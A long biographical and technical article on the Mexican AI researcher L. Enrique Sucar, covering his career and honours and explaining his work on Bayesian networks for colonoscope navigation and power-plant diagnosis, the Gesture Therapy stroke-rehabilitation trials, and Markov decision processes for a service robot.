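# L. Enrique Sucar: career and research in artificial intelligence

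## Education, posts and honours

Luis Enrique Sucar Succar is a Mexican computer scientist who works on reasoning under uncertainty, or how a machine can draw conclusions and choose actions when its information is incomplete or unreliable. He is a senior research scientist at the National Institute of Astrophysics, Optics and Electronics (INAOE) in Tonantzintla, Puebla, according to its staff page *Dr. Luis Enrique Sucar Succar*, updated on 4 June 2026. The page also credits him with graduate courses on causal reasoning and on probabilistic graphical models, which use a graph to encode which variables depend on which. His home page, *Luis Enrique Sucar*, lists five current research areas: learning causal models from data, reinforcement learning (learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them), virtual rehabilitation, classification with graphical models, and service robots.

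### Degrees and posts

Most of the dates in Sucar's career come from his *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists his degrees, jobs and visits by year up to about the middle of 2016. Later biographies follow the same sequence, mostly without years. The CV contains minor errors, such as a guest editorship dated 2010 to "2102", but nothing contradicts it on the main posts.

He studied electronics and communications engineering at Tec de Monterrey (ITESM), a private university, from 1976 to 1980, and graduated with an honourable mention. From 1980 to 1982 he studied for a master's degree at Stanford on a scholarship from Conacyt, then the federal science council. *L. Enrique Sucar*, an author page from the Information Resources Management Association (IRMA), gives the subject of this degree as electrical engineering, while INAOE's *Luis Enrique Sucar, PhD* gives it as computer systems. Sucar's curriculum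 vitae lists electrical engineering with "Computer Systems" in brackets, so this looks like one degree with a specialism.

In 1982 he joined the Electrical Research Institute in Cuernavaca as a researcher and project head, working on conventional control engineering. Until 1985 he was on the team that developed a remote terminal unit, a microprocessor device for electrical distribution networks. Industry produced several hundred of these units. From 1985 to 1988 he directed the development of a supervisory control system that the state electricity company, CFE, then ran in Morelia and Toluca. The papers he lists from those years concern microprocessors, real-time operating systems and the reliability of electronic equipment. His first listed paper on artificial intelligence, about a knowledge-based assistant for colonoscopy, dates from 1990, when he was in London.

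He was a doctoral student in computing at Imperial College from 1988 to 1992, again on a Conacyt scholarship. His thesis, "Probabilistic Reasoning in Knowledge-Based Vision Systems", dealt with applications in endoscopy, for which Sucar and Gillies extended the standard probabilistic models of the day in *Expressing Relational and Temporal Knowledge in Visual Probabilistic Networks* (1992). He also held a postdoctoral position at Imperial from November 1991 to July 1992, overlapping with the end of his doctorate. He had presumably finished most of the thesis by late 1991, but none of the biographies gives the month he received the degree.

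He went back to the Electrical Research Institute for two years, then became a full-time professor at Tec de Monterrey's Cuernavaca campus in January 1994 and stayed until December 2005. He had taught there since 1983 alongside his research job, except during his years in London, and had also taught at CENIDET, a technology research centre in the same city. His course titles changed with the field's vocabulary, from "Reasoning under uncertainty" in 1995 to "Probabilistic networks" in 1996 and "Probabilistic graphical models" from 1998.

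INAOE hired Sucar in 2006, after he had sat on its external evaluation board from 2001 to 2005. INAOE's *Nombramiento del Dr. Enrique Sucar Succar, como Director de Investigación* (2011) proposes him to the governing board as research director, a job he had been doing in an acting capacity since 1 March 2011. The director coordinates research plans across the institute's four areas (astrophysics, optics, electronics and computer science) and oversees the library and the central computing service. Sucar dates the post to 2011–2013, without giving months. A 2015 INAOE staff list gives his grade as "Titular C", while his 2016 curriculum vitae gives "Titular D". A promotion in between would explain the difference.

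The short biographies mention research stays at four institutions, and the curriculum vitae supplies the dates:

- Imperial College, July 1995, with support from the Royal Society, for work on Bayesian networks.
- The University of British Columbia, September 2003 to August 2004, a sabbatical year in robotics and artificial intelligence.
- INRIA, the French computing research institute, in Grenoble, July to September 2008, on autonomous vehicles and Bayesian perception.
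- CREATE-NET, a research centre in Trento, Italy, February to July 2015, on ubiquitous computing for health.

He lists a fifth, at Bosporus University in Istanbul in July and August 2014, which is not in the short biographies. European funding for one health-computing project paid for his time in Istanbul and Trento.

### Prizes, memberships and offices

His best-known honour is the 2016 National Science Prize, the Mexican government's highest award for science. *Abierta convocatoria al Premio Nacional de Ciencias 2016* (López, 2016) reports that the prize goes to individuals whose teaching, research or public communication has advanced science, technology or innovation, and that the work need not date from the year of the award. Sucar won in the field of technology, innovation and design together with Lourival Possani, a biologist with a doctorate in molecular biophysics. There were 97 candidacies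 in all, according to the education ministry's announcement as reported by the news outlet Palco Quintanarroense. Institutions around the country proposed jurors, and a draw before a notary selected the jury for each field. The published account of Sucar lists his degrees, employers and research stays but does not name the inventions or results that persuaded the jury.

Two state governments have recognised his applied work. Nuevo León gave him its TECNOS award in 2014. COMROB's *Dr. Luis Enrique Sucar Succar* (2021), a speaker's biography for the Mexican robotics congress, links the award to Gesture Therapy, his rehabilitation system for stroke patients. He has since started a company to sell the system. In September 2019, a committee of the Congreso del Estado de Puebla ratified him as a winner of the "Luis Rivera Terrazas" state prize, in the category of applied research and technological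 development. Evaluation committees drawn from several institutions had chosen one winner per category.

Rank in the National System of Researchers, the federal scheme that grades scientists, is a steadier measure of standing because it depends on repeated evaluation over decades. Sucar entered in 1984 and reached level III, the highest numbered level, in January 2011. He is now an emeritus member. *Resultados de la Convocatoria 2026 para el Investigadora o Investigador Nacional Emérito* (2026), from Secihti, the science ministry that replaced Conahcyt, defines the distinction as public recognition for people who have excelled in the quality of their research, in training other scientists and in strengthening research in Mexico. C3 UNAM's *Julia Tagüeña y Humberto Carrillo, investigadores asociados al C3, son nombrados eméritos* (2026) adds that it requires a long career in Mexico and clear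 leadership. For the 2024 round, Conahcyt's *Resultados de la Convocatoria para Investigadora o Investigador Nacional Emérito 2024* (2024) made the distinction lifelong.

None of Sucar's biographies gives the year of his own appointment as emeritus. A second INAOE page with the same title as the first, *Dr. Luis Enrique Sucar Succar*, written for the biomedical master's programme, still lists him at level III and mentions a book from 2021. The staff page of June 2026 lists him as emeritus. The ministry announced the 2026 results only on 20 August, so he must have received the rank in an earlier round, probably after 2021.

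Sucar has been a member of the Mexican Academy of Sciences since 2006. He gives the year he joined the Academy of Engineering as 2013 in two places and 2014 in another. He joined the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in 1982, became a senior member in 2009 and is now a life senior member.

Sucar has also been president of three national bodies. He led the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence from 2000 to 2002, after two years as vice-president, and in the same period helped to found MICAI, the Mexican International Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The dates of his other two presidencies are not firmly established.

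Sucar was a founding member of the Mexican Academy of Computing (Academia Mexicana de Computación). He gave his term as its vice-president as 2015–2018, and the academy's *La Computación en México por Especialidades Académicas* (2017) lists him in that office under Luis Pineda. CIC IPN's *Premio Nacional de Computación 2021 para Juan Humberto Sossa Azuela* (2021) reported that Carlos Coello was president by 18 November 2021, when he presented the academy's annual prize. Sucar was president between Pineda and Coello, most likely from 2018 if he completed his term as vice-president.

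The Mexican Robotics Federation organises the national robotics tournament and represents RoboCup, the international robot competition, in Mexico. Sucar was a founder and sat on its executive council from 2011. He became president between 2016, when he did not claim the post, and 2021, when COMROB credited him with it. He had left the post by February 2026, when Secihti (2026) signed an agreement with the federation, then led by José Martínez Carranza.

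His most prominent post abroad was on the advisory board of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main general conferences. The post appears in several biographies without a year; Sucar dates it to 2001. He was on the organising committee of the 2003 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, the specialist meeting in his research area, and has been an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition*, *Computational Intelligence* and *Computación y Sistemas*.

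### Publications and theses

Biographies give considerably different totals for his output, mostly because they were written at different times.

| Source | Date | Publications | Theses supervised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IRMA | undated | over 100 | 16 doctoral |
| INAOE, board proposal | 2011 | over 150 | over 50, all levels |
| Sucar, curriculum vitae | about mid-2016 | 313 entries | 77, all levels |
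| COMROB | 2021 | over 300 | over 80, all levels |
| INAOE, biomedical programme | 2021 or later | over 300 | over 90, all levels |

The figure of 313 covers the books, edited volumes, chapters, journal articles, conference papers and workshop papers listed in his curriculum vitae. It is slightly too high because a few papers appear twice. The curriculum vitae also helps to date the IRMA page, which gives 16 completed doctorates, because his total was 16 only between September 2010 and December 2014.

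The 85 items listed as Sucar's journal articles by 2016 include a fair number of conference papers from Springer's *Lecture Notes* series. dblp, a computer science bibliography with its own categories, listed only 78 journal articles on its *Luis Enrique Sucar* page by 2024. The dblp figure is better for comparing him with other researchers.

Of the 77 theses, 21 were doctoral, 51 master's and 5 undergraduate. Twelve of the doctorates were at Tec de Monterrey, six at INAOE, two at the University of Salford in England and one in Havana. So most of his doctoral students up to 2016 date from his years in Cuernavaca, which the short biographies mention only briefly.

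The patent count is the least reliable of his totals. INAOE credited him with two patents in 2011, COMROB with eight in 2021, and INAOE with two again in the later biography. His own list has two patents for rehabilitation devices, which Mexico granted in July 2014 and February 2015, and five applications in the United States, Canada and Europe. The two that INAOE counted in 2011 were therefore probably applications, and COMROB's eight may include applications too.

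### Bayesian networks

Most of this work uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct dependence. Each node has a table of its probabilities given its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it), and the arrows may not form a loop. Papers from the early 1990s, including Sucar's, often call it a probabilistic network. *Probabilistic Frameworks*, an overview of methods for computer vision, credits Judea Pearl with advocating the approach and notes that vision researchers adopted it more widely than its main rival, the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence, which requires much more computation.

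These networks address a problem of size. To reason with probabilities about several variables at once, a program needs their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of their values. With n yes/no variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The probabilities must add up to one, so the last can be calculated from the others. That leaves 2ⁿ − 1 numbers for somebody to supply, and each extra variable roughly doubles that count.

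Now put the variables in an order such that parents come before their children. The rules of probability always allow the joint distribution to be split into a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones, but that alone saves nothing. The saving comes from an assumption: once the values of its parents are known, a variable does not depend on any of the other earlier variables. The product then shrinks to

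P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Take a pump that may have a fault (F), a gauge that may read low pressure (L) and a thermometer that may read high temperature (T). A fault makes both readings more likely, so one arrow runs from F to L and another from F to T. The formula becomes

P(F, L, T) = P(F) × P(L | F) × P(T | F)

The full joint distribution would need 2³ − 1 = 7 numbers. The network needs 5: one for F, two for L (the chance of a low reading with and without a fault) and two for T. This reduction is small, but it grows quickly with more values or variables. If each variable had five possible values, the count would fall from 124 to 44. For thirty yes/no variables with at most three parents each, it would fall from more than a billion to at most 240. COMROB describes the graph as breaking a large problem into many small ones.

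Once the tables are filled in, the program can infer causes from readings. Suppose that 1% of pumps are faulty, and that a faulty pump gives a low pressure reading 90% of the time and a sound pump does so 5% of the time. For high temperature readings, suppose the figures are 80% and 10%. A low pressure reading alone raises the probability of a fault from 1% to about 15%, and adding a high temperature reading raises it to about 59%.

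That last number is reliable only if the model is right to omit an arrow between L and T. If both instruments share a power supply that sometimes fails, they will go wrong together, and the program will count one piece of evidence as two. Adding an arrow from L to T would fix the model, but the table for T would then need four numbers instead of two, bringing the total back to seven.

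## Probabilistic networks for endoscopy and power plants

A missing arrow of this kind caused trouble in Sucar's doctoral work at Imperial College. He and Duncan Gillies, a computer scientist in the same department, were writing a program to interpret colonoscope images, and two of its measurements turned out to carry some of the same information. Some years later, in Cuernavaca, Sucar and Gustavo Arroyo-Figueroa of the Electrical Research Institute extended Bayesian networks to faults that unfold over time and tested the method on data from a power-plant simulator.

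### Finding the lumen

A colonoscope is a flexible tube with a camera and a lamp at its tip. The doctor bends the tip with two wheels while pushing the tube through the bowel, and has to aim at the lumen, the open channel down the middle. Poor steering hurts the patient and can perforate the bowel wall. Sucar and Gillies write that steering is hard because the colon contracts and moves, fluid and bubbles block the view, and pockets in the wall (diverticula) look like the lumen. The tube can also loop inside the colon, which makes the tip move unexpectedly. They wanted a program that could help the doctor navigate and suggest the right action to trainees.

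They began with about 60 if-then rules, compiled with the help of an expert from St Mark's Hospital in London, then turned them into a network. Objects such as the lumen are at the top, regions and parts of objects are in the middle, and features measured from the image are at the bottom. The arrows point downwards because the object causes what the camera sees. The lumen, for instance, causes a large dark region. *Automated Endoscope Navigation and Advisory System from medical imaging* (Kwoh, Khan and Gillies, 1999) explains that the deepest part of the view is roughly the darkest because the lamp is so close to the camera. Sucar's program also used shading to estimate which way the colon wall slopes, since most of the slopes point towards the lumen.

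The program reasons from the features back to the object. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 0.7 of all frames show the lumen, and that the program finds a large dark region in 0.9 of those frames and in 0.2 of the others. When it finds one, the probability that the frame shows the lumen is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

When it finds none, the same calculation gives 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23.

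### Relations and movement

This resembles medical diagnosis, with the lumen as the disease and the dark region as the symptom. Critics, among whom Sucar and Gillies cite Fox and Quinlan, had objected that such networks were good for little besides diagnosis. Vision also requires knowledge of where things are relative to each other and how they change from one image to the next. The 1992 paper was an attempt to represent both in a network.

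Under one rule, a bright region surrounding a small dark one indicates a diverticulum. A simple network would have an arrow from the diverticulum to each region, so it would treat a bright ring around a dark patch and two patches side by side as the same evidence. Sucar and Gillies added a node for the spatial relation between the regions. The program can calculate the node's value directly from the image once it has found both regions. They also drew a probabilistic arrow from the diverticulum to this node, because a diverticulum tends to produce that arrangement, although the viewpoint can also produce it by chance.

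Since the program always has the relation's value, they could delete the links that showed how to calculate it and treat the relation as one more observed feature. The network is then a tree, and Judea Pearl had published an efficient way to update probabilities in trees. But using a tree means assuming that, once the object is known, the relation is independent of the two regions used to calculate it. That may be a reasonable approximation, but the paper reports no test of it.

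They handled time in two ways. For an object recognisable in a single frame, they added a node for the same object in the previous frame. The endoscope moves slowly, so a lumen in one frame is probably still there in the next. In the invented example, suppose the program is certain that the last frame showed the lumen, and the lumen has a 0.95 probability of staying in view. Then 0.95 replaces 0.7. A dark region now raises the probability to about 0.99, and a frame without one, perhaps because of bubbles, lowers it to about 0.70 instead of 0.23. However, a mistake in one frame also carries over to the next.

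Other objects can only be identified by comparing several frames. A yellow, green or brown spot could be something in the colon or dirt on the lens. If the spot stays in the same place in the image while the endoscope moves, it is dirt. The network for this rule has "dirt spot" at the top, with arrows to the coloured region in each of several successive frames and to a node for the distance between the regions. A distance close to zero is evidence of dirt. The program must first match the regions across frames by shape, size and colour, and the paper takes that step for granted.

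This answer to the critics is only partly convincing. Sucar and Gillies showed that a network can represent both spatial relations and change over time and still be simple enough to compute with. But they worked through only four examples and left the experiments for later. Someone also has to draw each relation into the graph in advance. Unlike their networks, predicate calculus, which they mention as a richer language, can state a rule once for any number of objects.

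### Counting frames or asking the expert

A working system needs real values in place of the invented ones. Pearl and most of the other founders of the field interpreted the probabilities in a network as degrees of belief, according to Gillies and Sudbury (2012), in *Should Causal Models always be Markovian*. The Gillies here is Donald Gillies, a philosopher, who worked with Sucar and Duncan Gillies on the opposite view. In *Handling uncertainty in knowledge-based computer vision* (1991), the three of them argued that an objective interpretation, based on frequencies, lets data improve both the numbers in a model and its structure. They turned this into a general method in *Objective Probabilities in Expert Systems* (1993). For the colonoscope it worked roughly as follows:

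1. Experts supply the structure, meaning the variables and the arrows between them.
2. An expert marks the lumen in frames from videotaped examinations.
3. The tables come from counts. If 900 of 1,000 lumen frames contain a large dark region, the table entry is 0.9.
4. Linear regression tests whether variables that the graph treats as independent really are. Where they are not, the builders change the graph.

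Gillies and Sudbury describe one such test. In the first version of the network, the large dark region had arrows to three measurements: its size, its average brightness and the variance of its brightness. The graph therefore implied that, among frames with a large dark region, the three measurements should be independent of one another. Size passed the test against the other two, but average brightness and variance were strongly correlated. This is not very surprising, because brightness cannot go below zero, so a nearly black region has little room to vary. After the team removed variance from the network, recognition of the lumen improved on every measure and the program ran faster.

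The simplest repair for two correlated measurements is to remove one. Imperial College London's *Probabilistic Inference*, Duncan Gillies's account of this research, also lists adding a node and adding an arrow. Kwoh and colleagues point out that removing a measurement usually loses information, because two measurements are seldom perfectly correlated. Sucar added a node by asking an expert how to combine the two measurements, which Kwoh and colleagues considered very hard for the expert. They instead proposed a hidden node, which has no data. A program adjusts the node's probability tables in small steps to improve the network's predictions.

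There is a respectable case for using degrees of belief instead. The statistician Dennis Lindley, in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), interpreted probability as degree of belief and argued that it was the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He was arguing against fuzzy logic and belief functions, though, not the 1993 method. The practical argument seems stronger. A doctor can estimate the probability of something that is on none of the tapes, and the estimate can be revised later with data. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the doctor's estimate of 0.9 counts as ten imaginary frames, nine of them with a dark region. If 32 of the first 40 real frames have one, the combined estimate is (9 + 32) / (10 + 40) = 0.82. After several thousand real frames, the doctor's estimate would hardly affect the result.

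Donald Gillies presented the argument to philosophers in *Handling Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the Bayesian Controversy* (2004). In reply, Hartmann objected in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications* (2004) that a Bayesian network works the same way whichever interpretation its builder prefers. Hartmann agreed that measured frequencies had done better than experts' averaged estimates in Gillies's medical example, but was not impressed, because an expert's number is just a guess at the frequency. This seems right, and it makes the 1993 method good advice for people who have videotapes from which to measure frequencies, but much less useful to people who don't.

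Even a long tape can provide less data than its number of frames suggests, because successive frames are not independent. A frequency of 0.9 measured on 100 independent frames has a standard error of 0.03, and on 10 frames it is more than 0.09. The 1992 paper relies on each frame resembling the one before, and this resemblance means that a thousand frames from one examination are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The shortage of data is greatest for rare objects such as dirt spots.

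Linear regression can also miss dependence between variables. Shah (2025), in the lecture slides *Conditional independence*, gives the standard result that zero correlation guarantees independence when two variables are jointly Gaussian (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). This does not hold in general. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², then Y depends entirely on X, yet their correlation is zero and the best-fitting straight line is flat. A network could therefore pass the regression test and still count the same evidence twice.

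The number of tests also grows quickly. Three measurements under one parent form three pairs, but thirty form 435. Hartmann thought the approach suited problems with reliable causal knowledge and few variables, and accepted that Gillies's medical example met both conditions.

In the best-known result from the endoscopy work, Gillies and Sudbury report that an early system based purely on logic gave the right interpretation and advice about the lumen in 39% of cases, while the Bayesian network was right in over 90%. This is good evidence for using probability instead of rules alone. It is little evidence on whether observed frequencies work better than expert opinions, because testing that would require running the same network with an expert's estimates in its tables. Kwoh and colleagues also found that Sucar's network outperformed a rule base, although it still misclassified some images.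 In their own later tests, a network with a hidden node reached about 75%, compared with 64% for a plain network. They do not say exactly what these percentages measure. The figures presumably come from a different task or different images, since 64% is far below 90%.

In *Probabilistic Reasoning in High-Level Vision*, Sucar and Gillies (1994) extended the approach into a general framework for computer vision and reported good results on a realistic endoscopy problem. Kwoh and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the group had built a navigation and advisory system. None of these accounts describes a trial in which a doctor steered by the program's advice, so they are not evidence of clinical use.

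### Nodes that hold a time

The lumen network accounted for time by using information from the previous frame. In a power plant, however, a fault's effects can take minutes to appear, and the length of the delay may help identify the fault. Arroyo-Figueroa wrote a doctoral thesis on this problem at Tec de Monterrey, where Sucar was then a professor, and the two published their method in *A Temporal Bayesian Network for Diagnosis and Prediction* (1999).

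The usual approach was a dynamic Bayesian network, which copies all the variables at every time step and links each copy to the next. Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar compare it with their own approach using the example of a car accident, which they adapted from *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning with Endogenous Change* (Hanks, Madigan and Gavrin, 1995) with different numbers. A collision can cause a head injury and internal bleeding. The head injury makes the pupils dilate, and both injuries make the pulse and blood pressure unstable. Heavy bleeding destabilizes them in 10 to 30 minutes, slight bleeding in 30 to 60, and a head injury within 10. A dynamic network needs ten-minute steps to separate these cases, so covering the hour, including both its start and end, takes seven copies of five variables, or 35 nodes.

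Most of those copies record that nothing has happened. Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar therefore used one node per event and put the time inside it. Each value of a temporal node is a pair, consisting of a new state and the interval in which the change occurs. The node for vital signs has four values:

- unstable, after 0 to 10 minutes
- unstable, after 10 to 30 minutes
- unstable, after 30 to 60 minutes
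- still normal after 60 minutes

The collision and the two injuries are instantaneous, so their nodes need no intervals. The model represents the whole accident with five nodes, whose probability tables need 33 numbers. Because the model is still an ordinary Bayesian network, the standard methods of updating probabilities work on it unchanged. In the example, the probability that a collision is severe is 36.8%, and it rises to about 65% if the driver is known to have a head injury. Intervals can differ in length and number from node to node, which a fixed time step does not allow.

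The intervals are measured from the parent event, so the network has no reference time until an event occurs. If the first event the program detects is at the top of the network, such as the collision, it enters that value at once. If it first detects an effect, such as unstable vital signs, it cannot yet determine which interval applies. It waits for a second event and uses the time between the two to choose the interval. Then it updates the other nodes to estimate what has probably happened and what will happen next. In the meantime, it can work out a scenario for each possible interval and show them all to the operator.

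The saving depends on each variable changing only once or twice in the period of interest. A variable that changes more often needs an extra node for each change, and a dynamic network would probably work better for a signal that goes up and down all day.

### The power-plant test

The test concerned a fossil-fuel power plant's steam drum, which passes steam to the superheater and water to the walls of the steam generator. Operators must keep the drum's water level within safe limits. Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar modelled four disturbances: an increase in load, and failures of the feedwater pump, feedwater valve and spray water valve. The four are difficult to tell apart because they set off similar sequences of alarms.

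Timing helps. A rise in feedwater flow can follow either a rise in pump current or a wider valve opening. With the pump the delay is 25 to 114 seconds, and with the valve it is 114 to 248 seconds. (The paper gives the pump's range in minutes, almost certainly a slip, since the two ranges meet at 114 and the pump's is supposed to be the earlier one.)

An experienced operator supplied the structure of the network. The intervals came from knowledge of the process combined with simulator data, and the probabilities came from the data alone. A full-scale simulator of a plant generated 1,000 records, of which 800 went into learning the probabilities and 200 into the test. In each test the authors told the network the values of some nodes and compared its conclusions about the others with what had actually happened in the simulation. They used two scores. One was accuracy, and the other was a relative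 Brier score:

score = 100 × (1 − average of (1 − P)²)

where P is the probability that the network gave to the correct value of a node.

| Task | Nodes observed | Mean Brier score, % (standard deviation) | Mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | the four disturbances | 87.4 (9.2) | 84.5 (15.0) |
| Diagnosis | final effects | 84.3 (8.1) | 80.0 (11.9) |
| Both | events in the middle | 95.9 (4.7) | 94.9 (8.6) |

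The Brier scores are less impressive than they look, because a network that gave the correct value a probability of only 0.6 every time would score 84%, about the same as the diagnosis result. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and on that measure the network was wrong about one node in five when it inferred causes from final effects, arguably the task an operator most needs help with. The paper suggests that scores were highest for events in the middle because those lie closer to all the nodes the network has to infer, and it attributes some of the differences to how the intervals were defined.

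These results are decent for a first test, but the training and test data came from the same simulator, so they do not show how well the network would perform with faulty sensors or in a plant that behaves differently from its model. The 1999 paper also does not test the network against any other method. It includes the dynamic network only in the accident example, to compare size.

Eight years later, Galán and colleagues (2007), including Sucar, made a proper comparison in *Comparison of two types of event Bayesian networks*. They built another event-based network for the same steam generator, with finer time steps. It generally performed better than the temporal-node network, and they thought the finer steps might be the reason. If so, the wide intervals that keep the temporal-node network compact also weaken its performance. They also found that existing ways of scoring Bayesian networks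 had limitations in this temporal setting and proposed a new one, which is another reason to treat the 1999 percentages with caution.

Arroyo-Figueroa and Sucar (2000) tried to turn the idea into a tool for control rooms with SEDRET, a system that used temporal nodes to assist power-plant operators. With a third colleague, they also designed a version that handled the vague terms operators tend to use when describing a process, in *Fuzzy intelligent system for the operation of fossil power plants*. None of these papers shows a plant running the method on live data. In 2009, Ibargüengoytia, Reyes and Flores surveyed the Electrical Research Institute's own aids for plant operators, and the diagnosis system they described used another kind of network. This is weak evidence that temporal nodes had not become the standard tool even at the institute where Arroyo-Figueroa worked.

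## Rehabilitation, robots and causal learning at INAOE

Sucar's endoscopy and power-plant networks mostly inferred what was happening, and a doctor or an operator decided what to do next. After he joined INAOE in 2006, more of his programs had to choose actions themselves. His home page lists three projects: Gesture Therapy, a virtual system for retraining the arm after a stroke; Markovito, a service robot; and causal discovery, the identification of causal relations between variables from observations, experiments or both.

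### Gesture Therapy

Sucar, Molina and colleagues report in *Gesture Therapy* (2009) that about 80% of stroke survivors lose movement skills in the arm and hand. Intensive practice can help even long after the stroke, but it takes up a therapist's time, and rehabilitation robots cost too much for homes and small clinics. Their system, Gesture Therapy, uses a cheap camera, an ordinary computer and games in which the patient cooks eggs, paints a wall or shops for groceries.

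The patient holds a coloured ball. The program stores the ball's colours, then searches each new frame for the region that matches them best, using a Bayesian filter that combines the new image with its previous estimate of the ball's position. It estimates the ball's distance from the camera by its apparent size, since a ball that looks half as wide is about twice as far away. The resulting three coordinates control the game.

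A later version put the ball on top of a gripper with a pressure sensor so that patients could exercise their fingers too. *Neural Reorganization Accompanying Upper Limb Motor Rehabilitation from Stroke* (Orihuela-Espina, Fernández del Castillo, Pasaye and colleagues, 2013) puts the cost at about $1,000 per unit. The camera can also track the patient's trunk, which helps the program detect what *Artificial intelligence system provides therapy for cerebral stroke sufferers* (Medical Xpress, 2015) calls compensation, moving the whole body instead of the affected arm.

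In the first trial, a calibration before each session measured how far the patient could reach in each direction, and a therapist chose the games. Sucar and colleagues planned for the program to adjust the space in which the patient had to move. It would infer tiredness from the time taken, the game score and the way the arm moved, then enlarge or shrink the space automatically. The plan followed earlier work by Hoey and others on a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands.

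In a separate project, the group assessed how a patient's arm moved. They trained one statistical model on healthy people's movements and another on the patient's, then used the distance between the two models as a score. They tried three measures of distance and kept the one that agreed best with the scales therapists use.

By 2013 a newer version could adapt to the patient in real time. In 2015 Medical Xpress reported that it adjusted the difficulty using movements recorded by the camera and pressure sensors.

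### What the clinical tests found

Two small trials at the National Institute of Neurology and Neurosurgery in Mexico City compared the games with conventional occupational therapy. Sucar and colleagues reported on 15 patients after 20 sessions of 45 minutes. *Actividades simuladas de la vida diaria para rehabilitación motora del miembro superior* (Sánchez-Villavicencio, Hernández-Franco and colleagues, 2009) covered 22 patients whose strokes were at least six months old. Both trials used the Fugl-Meyer scale, which scores how well a patient can move, and the Motricity Index, which scores strength.

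| Trial | Treatment | Patients | Fugl-Meyer, before and after | Motricity Index, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sucar and colleagues | Gesture Therapy | 7 or 8 | 31.3 → 45.1 | 31.5 → 45.1 |
| Sucar and colleagues | Occupational therapy | 8 or 7 | 23.5 → 37.5 | 56.6 → 68.2 |
| Sánchez-Villavicencio and colleagues | Gesture Therapy | 11 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 32.3 → 52.9 |
| Sánchez-Villavicencio and colleagues | Occupational therapy | 11 | 18.0 → 26.3 | 42.1 → 52.6 |

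In the 15-patient trial, the Fugl-Meyer gains were almost identical, 13.8 points with the games and 14.0 without. The paper is inconsistent about which group had eight patients. The Gesture Therapy group's Motricity figures are also so close to its Fugl-Meyer figures that they look like a copying error. Sucar and colleagues found no significant difference between the treatments, but a trial this small could have detected only a large one.

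In the 22-patient trial, patients who played the Gesture Therapy games gained 18.5 points on the Fugl-Meyer scale, against 8.3 for the control group, and their Motricity gain was also about twice as large. Sánchez-Villavicencio and colleagues concluded that the treatments gave similar results, because both groups had improved significantly, but that only compares each group with its own starting point. A direct comparison of the gains might have favoured the games, although it would have had to allow for the Gesture Therapy group's lower starting scores. The control patients also often skipped their home exercises, which could explain part of the gap.

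(The paper gives both 15 and 25 as the number of sessions. With three sessions a week for eight weeks, 25 is more plausible. Its group sizes of 23 and 22 at enrolment are probably misprints for 13 and 12, since 25 patients enrolled and three dropped out.)

Motivation was higher with the games in both trials. In the first, the average score for interest was 13 with the games and 4 without, and for usefulness 18 and 6. That could matter a lot at home, where no therapist is present to keep the patient going, but both trials took place in a hospital. The trials may also have shared some patients, because the 15-patient report presented its results as the first phase of a continuing trial.

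In 2013, Orihuela-Espina and colleagues scanned the brains of eight patients four times over 20 sessions. In the scanner, the patients watched a video of a game and imagined playing it, because the real gripper contained magnetic parts. All eight improved, and the scans suggested that the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum played a large part in the recovery. Patients with worse initial movement seemed to benefit most, but the researchers divided each gain by the starting score, which favours people who start low. A ten-point gain counts as 100% for someone who starts at 10 and 25% for someone who starts at 40. The scans had no control group, though natural recovery is less likely so long after a stroke.

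All three tests used versions without automatic adaptation, so they support the games as a form of exercise but provide no evidence that the adaptive program improves on a therapist's choices. Orihuela-Espina, Álvarez-Cardenas and colleagues (2013), in *New Developments in the Gesture Therapy Platform*, still counted only "two small clinical trials". In 2015 Sucar planned trials with about a hundred patients at several hospitals, aiming to make the therapy a commercial product. No title listed for Sucar in dblp since then mentions such a trial, but dblp is a computer science bibliography and could easily omit a medical journal.

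Sucar's company for developing and selling the system probably dates from about 2020 or later. An undated INAOE biography calls the company recent, without naming it, and already describes him as a former president of the Mexican Academy of Computing.

### Markovito and decisions under uncertainty

A service robot faces a similar problem of choosing actions with uncertain results. It may turn its wheels and slip, or reach for a cup and miss. Markovito's name presumably refers to the Markov decision process, a standard model for such choices. Sucar's lecture slides *Probabilistic Graphical Models* define it by four things:

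- a finite set of states, such as the robot's possible positions
- a finite set of actions
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s

The robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Looking only at the immediate reward would be short-sighted, so each state also gets a value V, the total reward the robot can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The Bellman equation relates the values to one another:

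V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A hypothetical robot has two states, "away from the user" and "with the user". Once it reaches the user, it stays there and earns 1 point per step. With γ = 0.9, that state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When away from the user, the robot can try a shortcut, which has no penalty and works half the time, or a careful route, which has a 1-point penalty and works 90% of the time. If it fails, it remains away from the user and can try again.

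If the robot always takes the shortcut, the value V of being away satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

so V ≈ 8.18. For the careful route,

V = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V)

and V ≈ 7.80. The robot should take the shortcut even though it fails five times as often, because a failure only costs time. If a wet floor cut the shortcut's success rate to 30%, its value would fall to about 7.30 and the careful route would be better. The switch comes at a success rate of about 39%.

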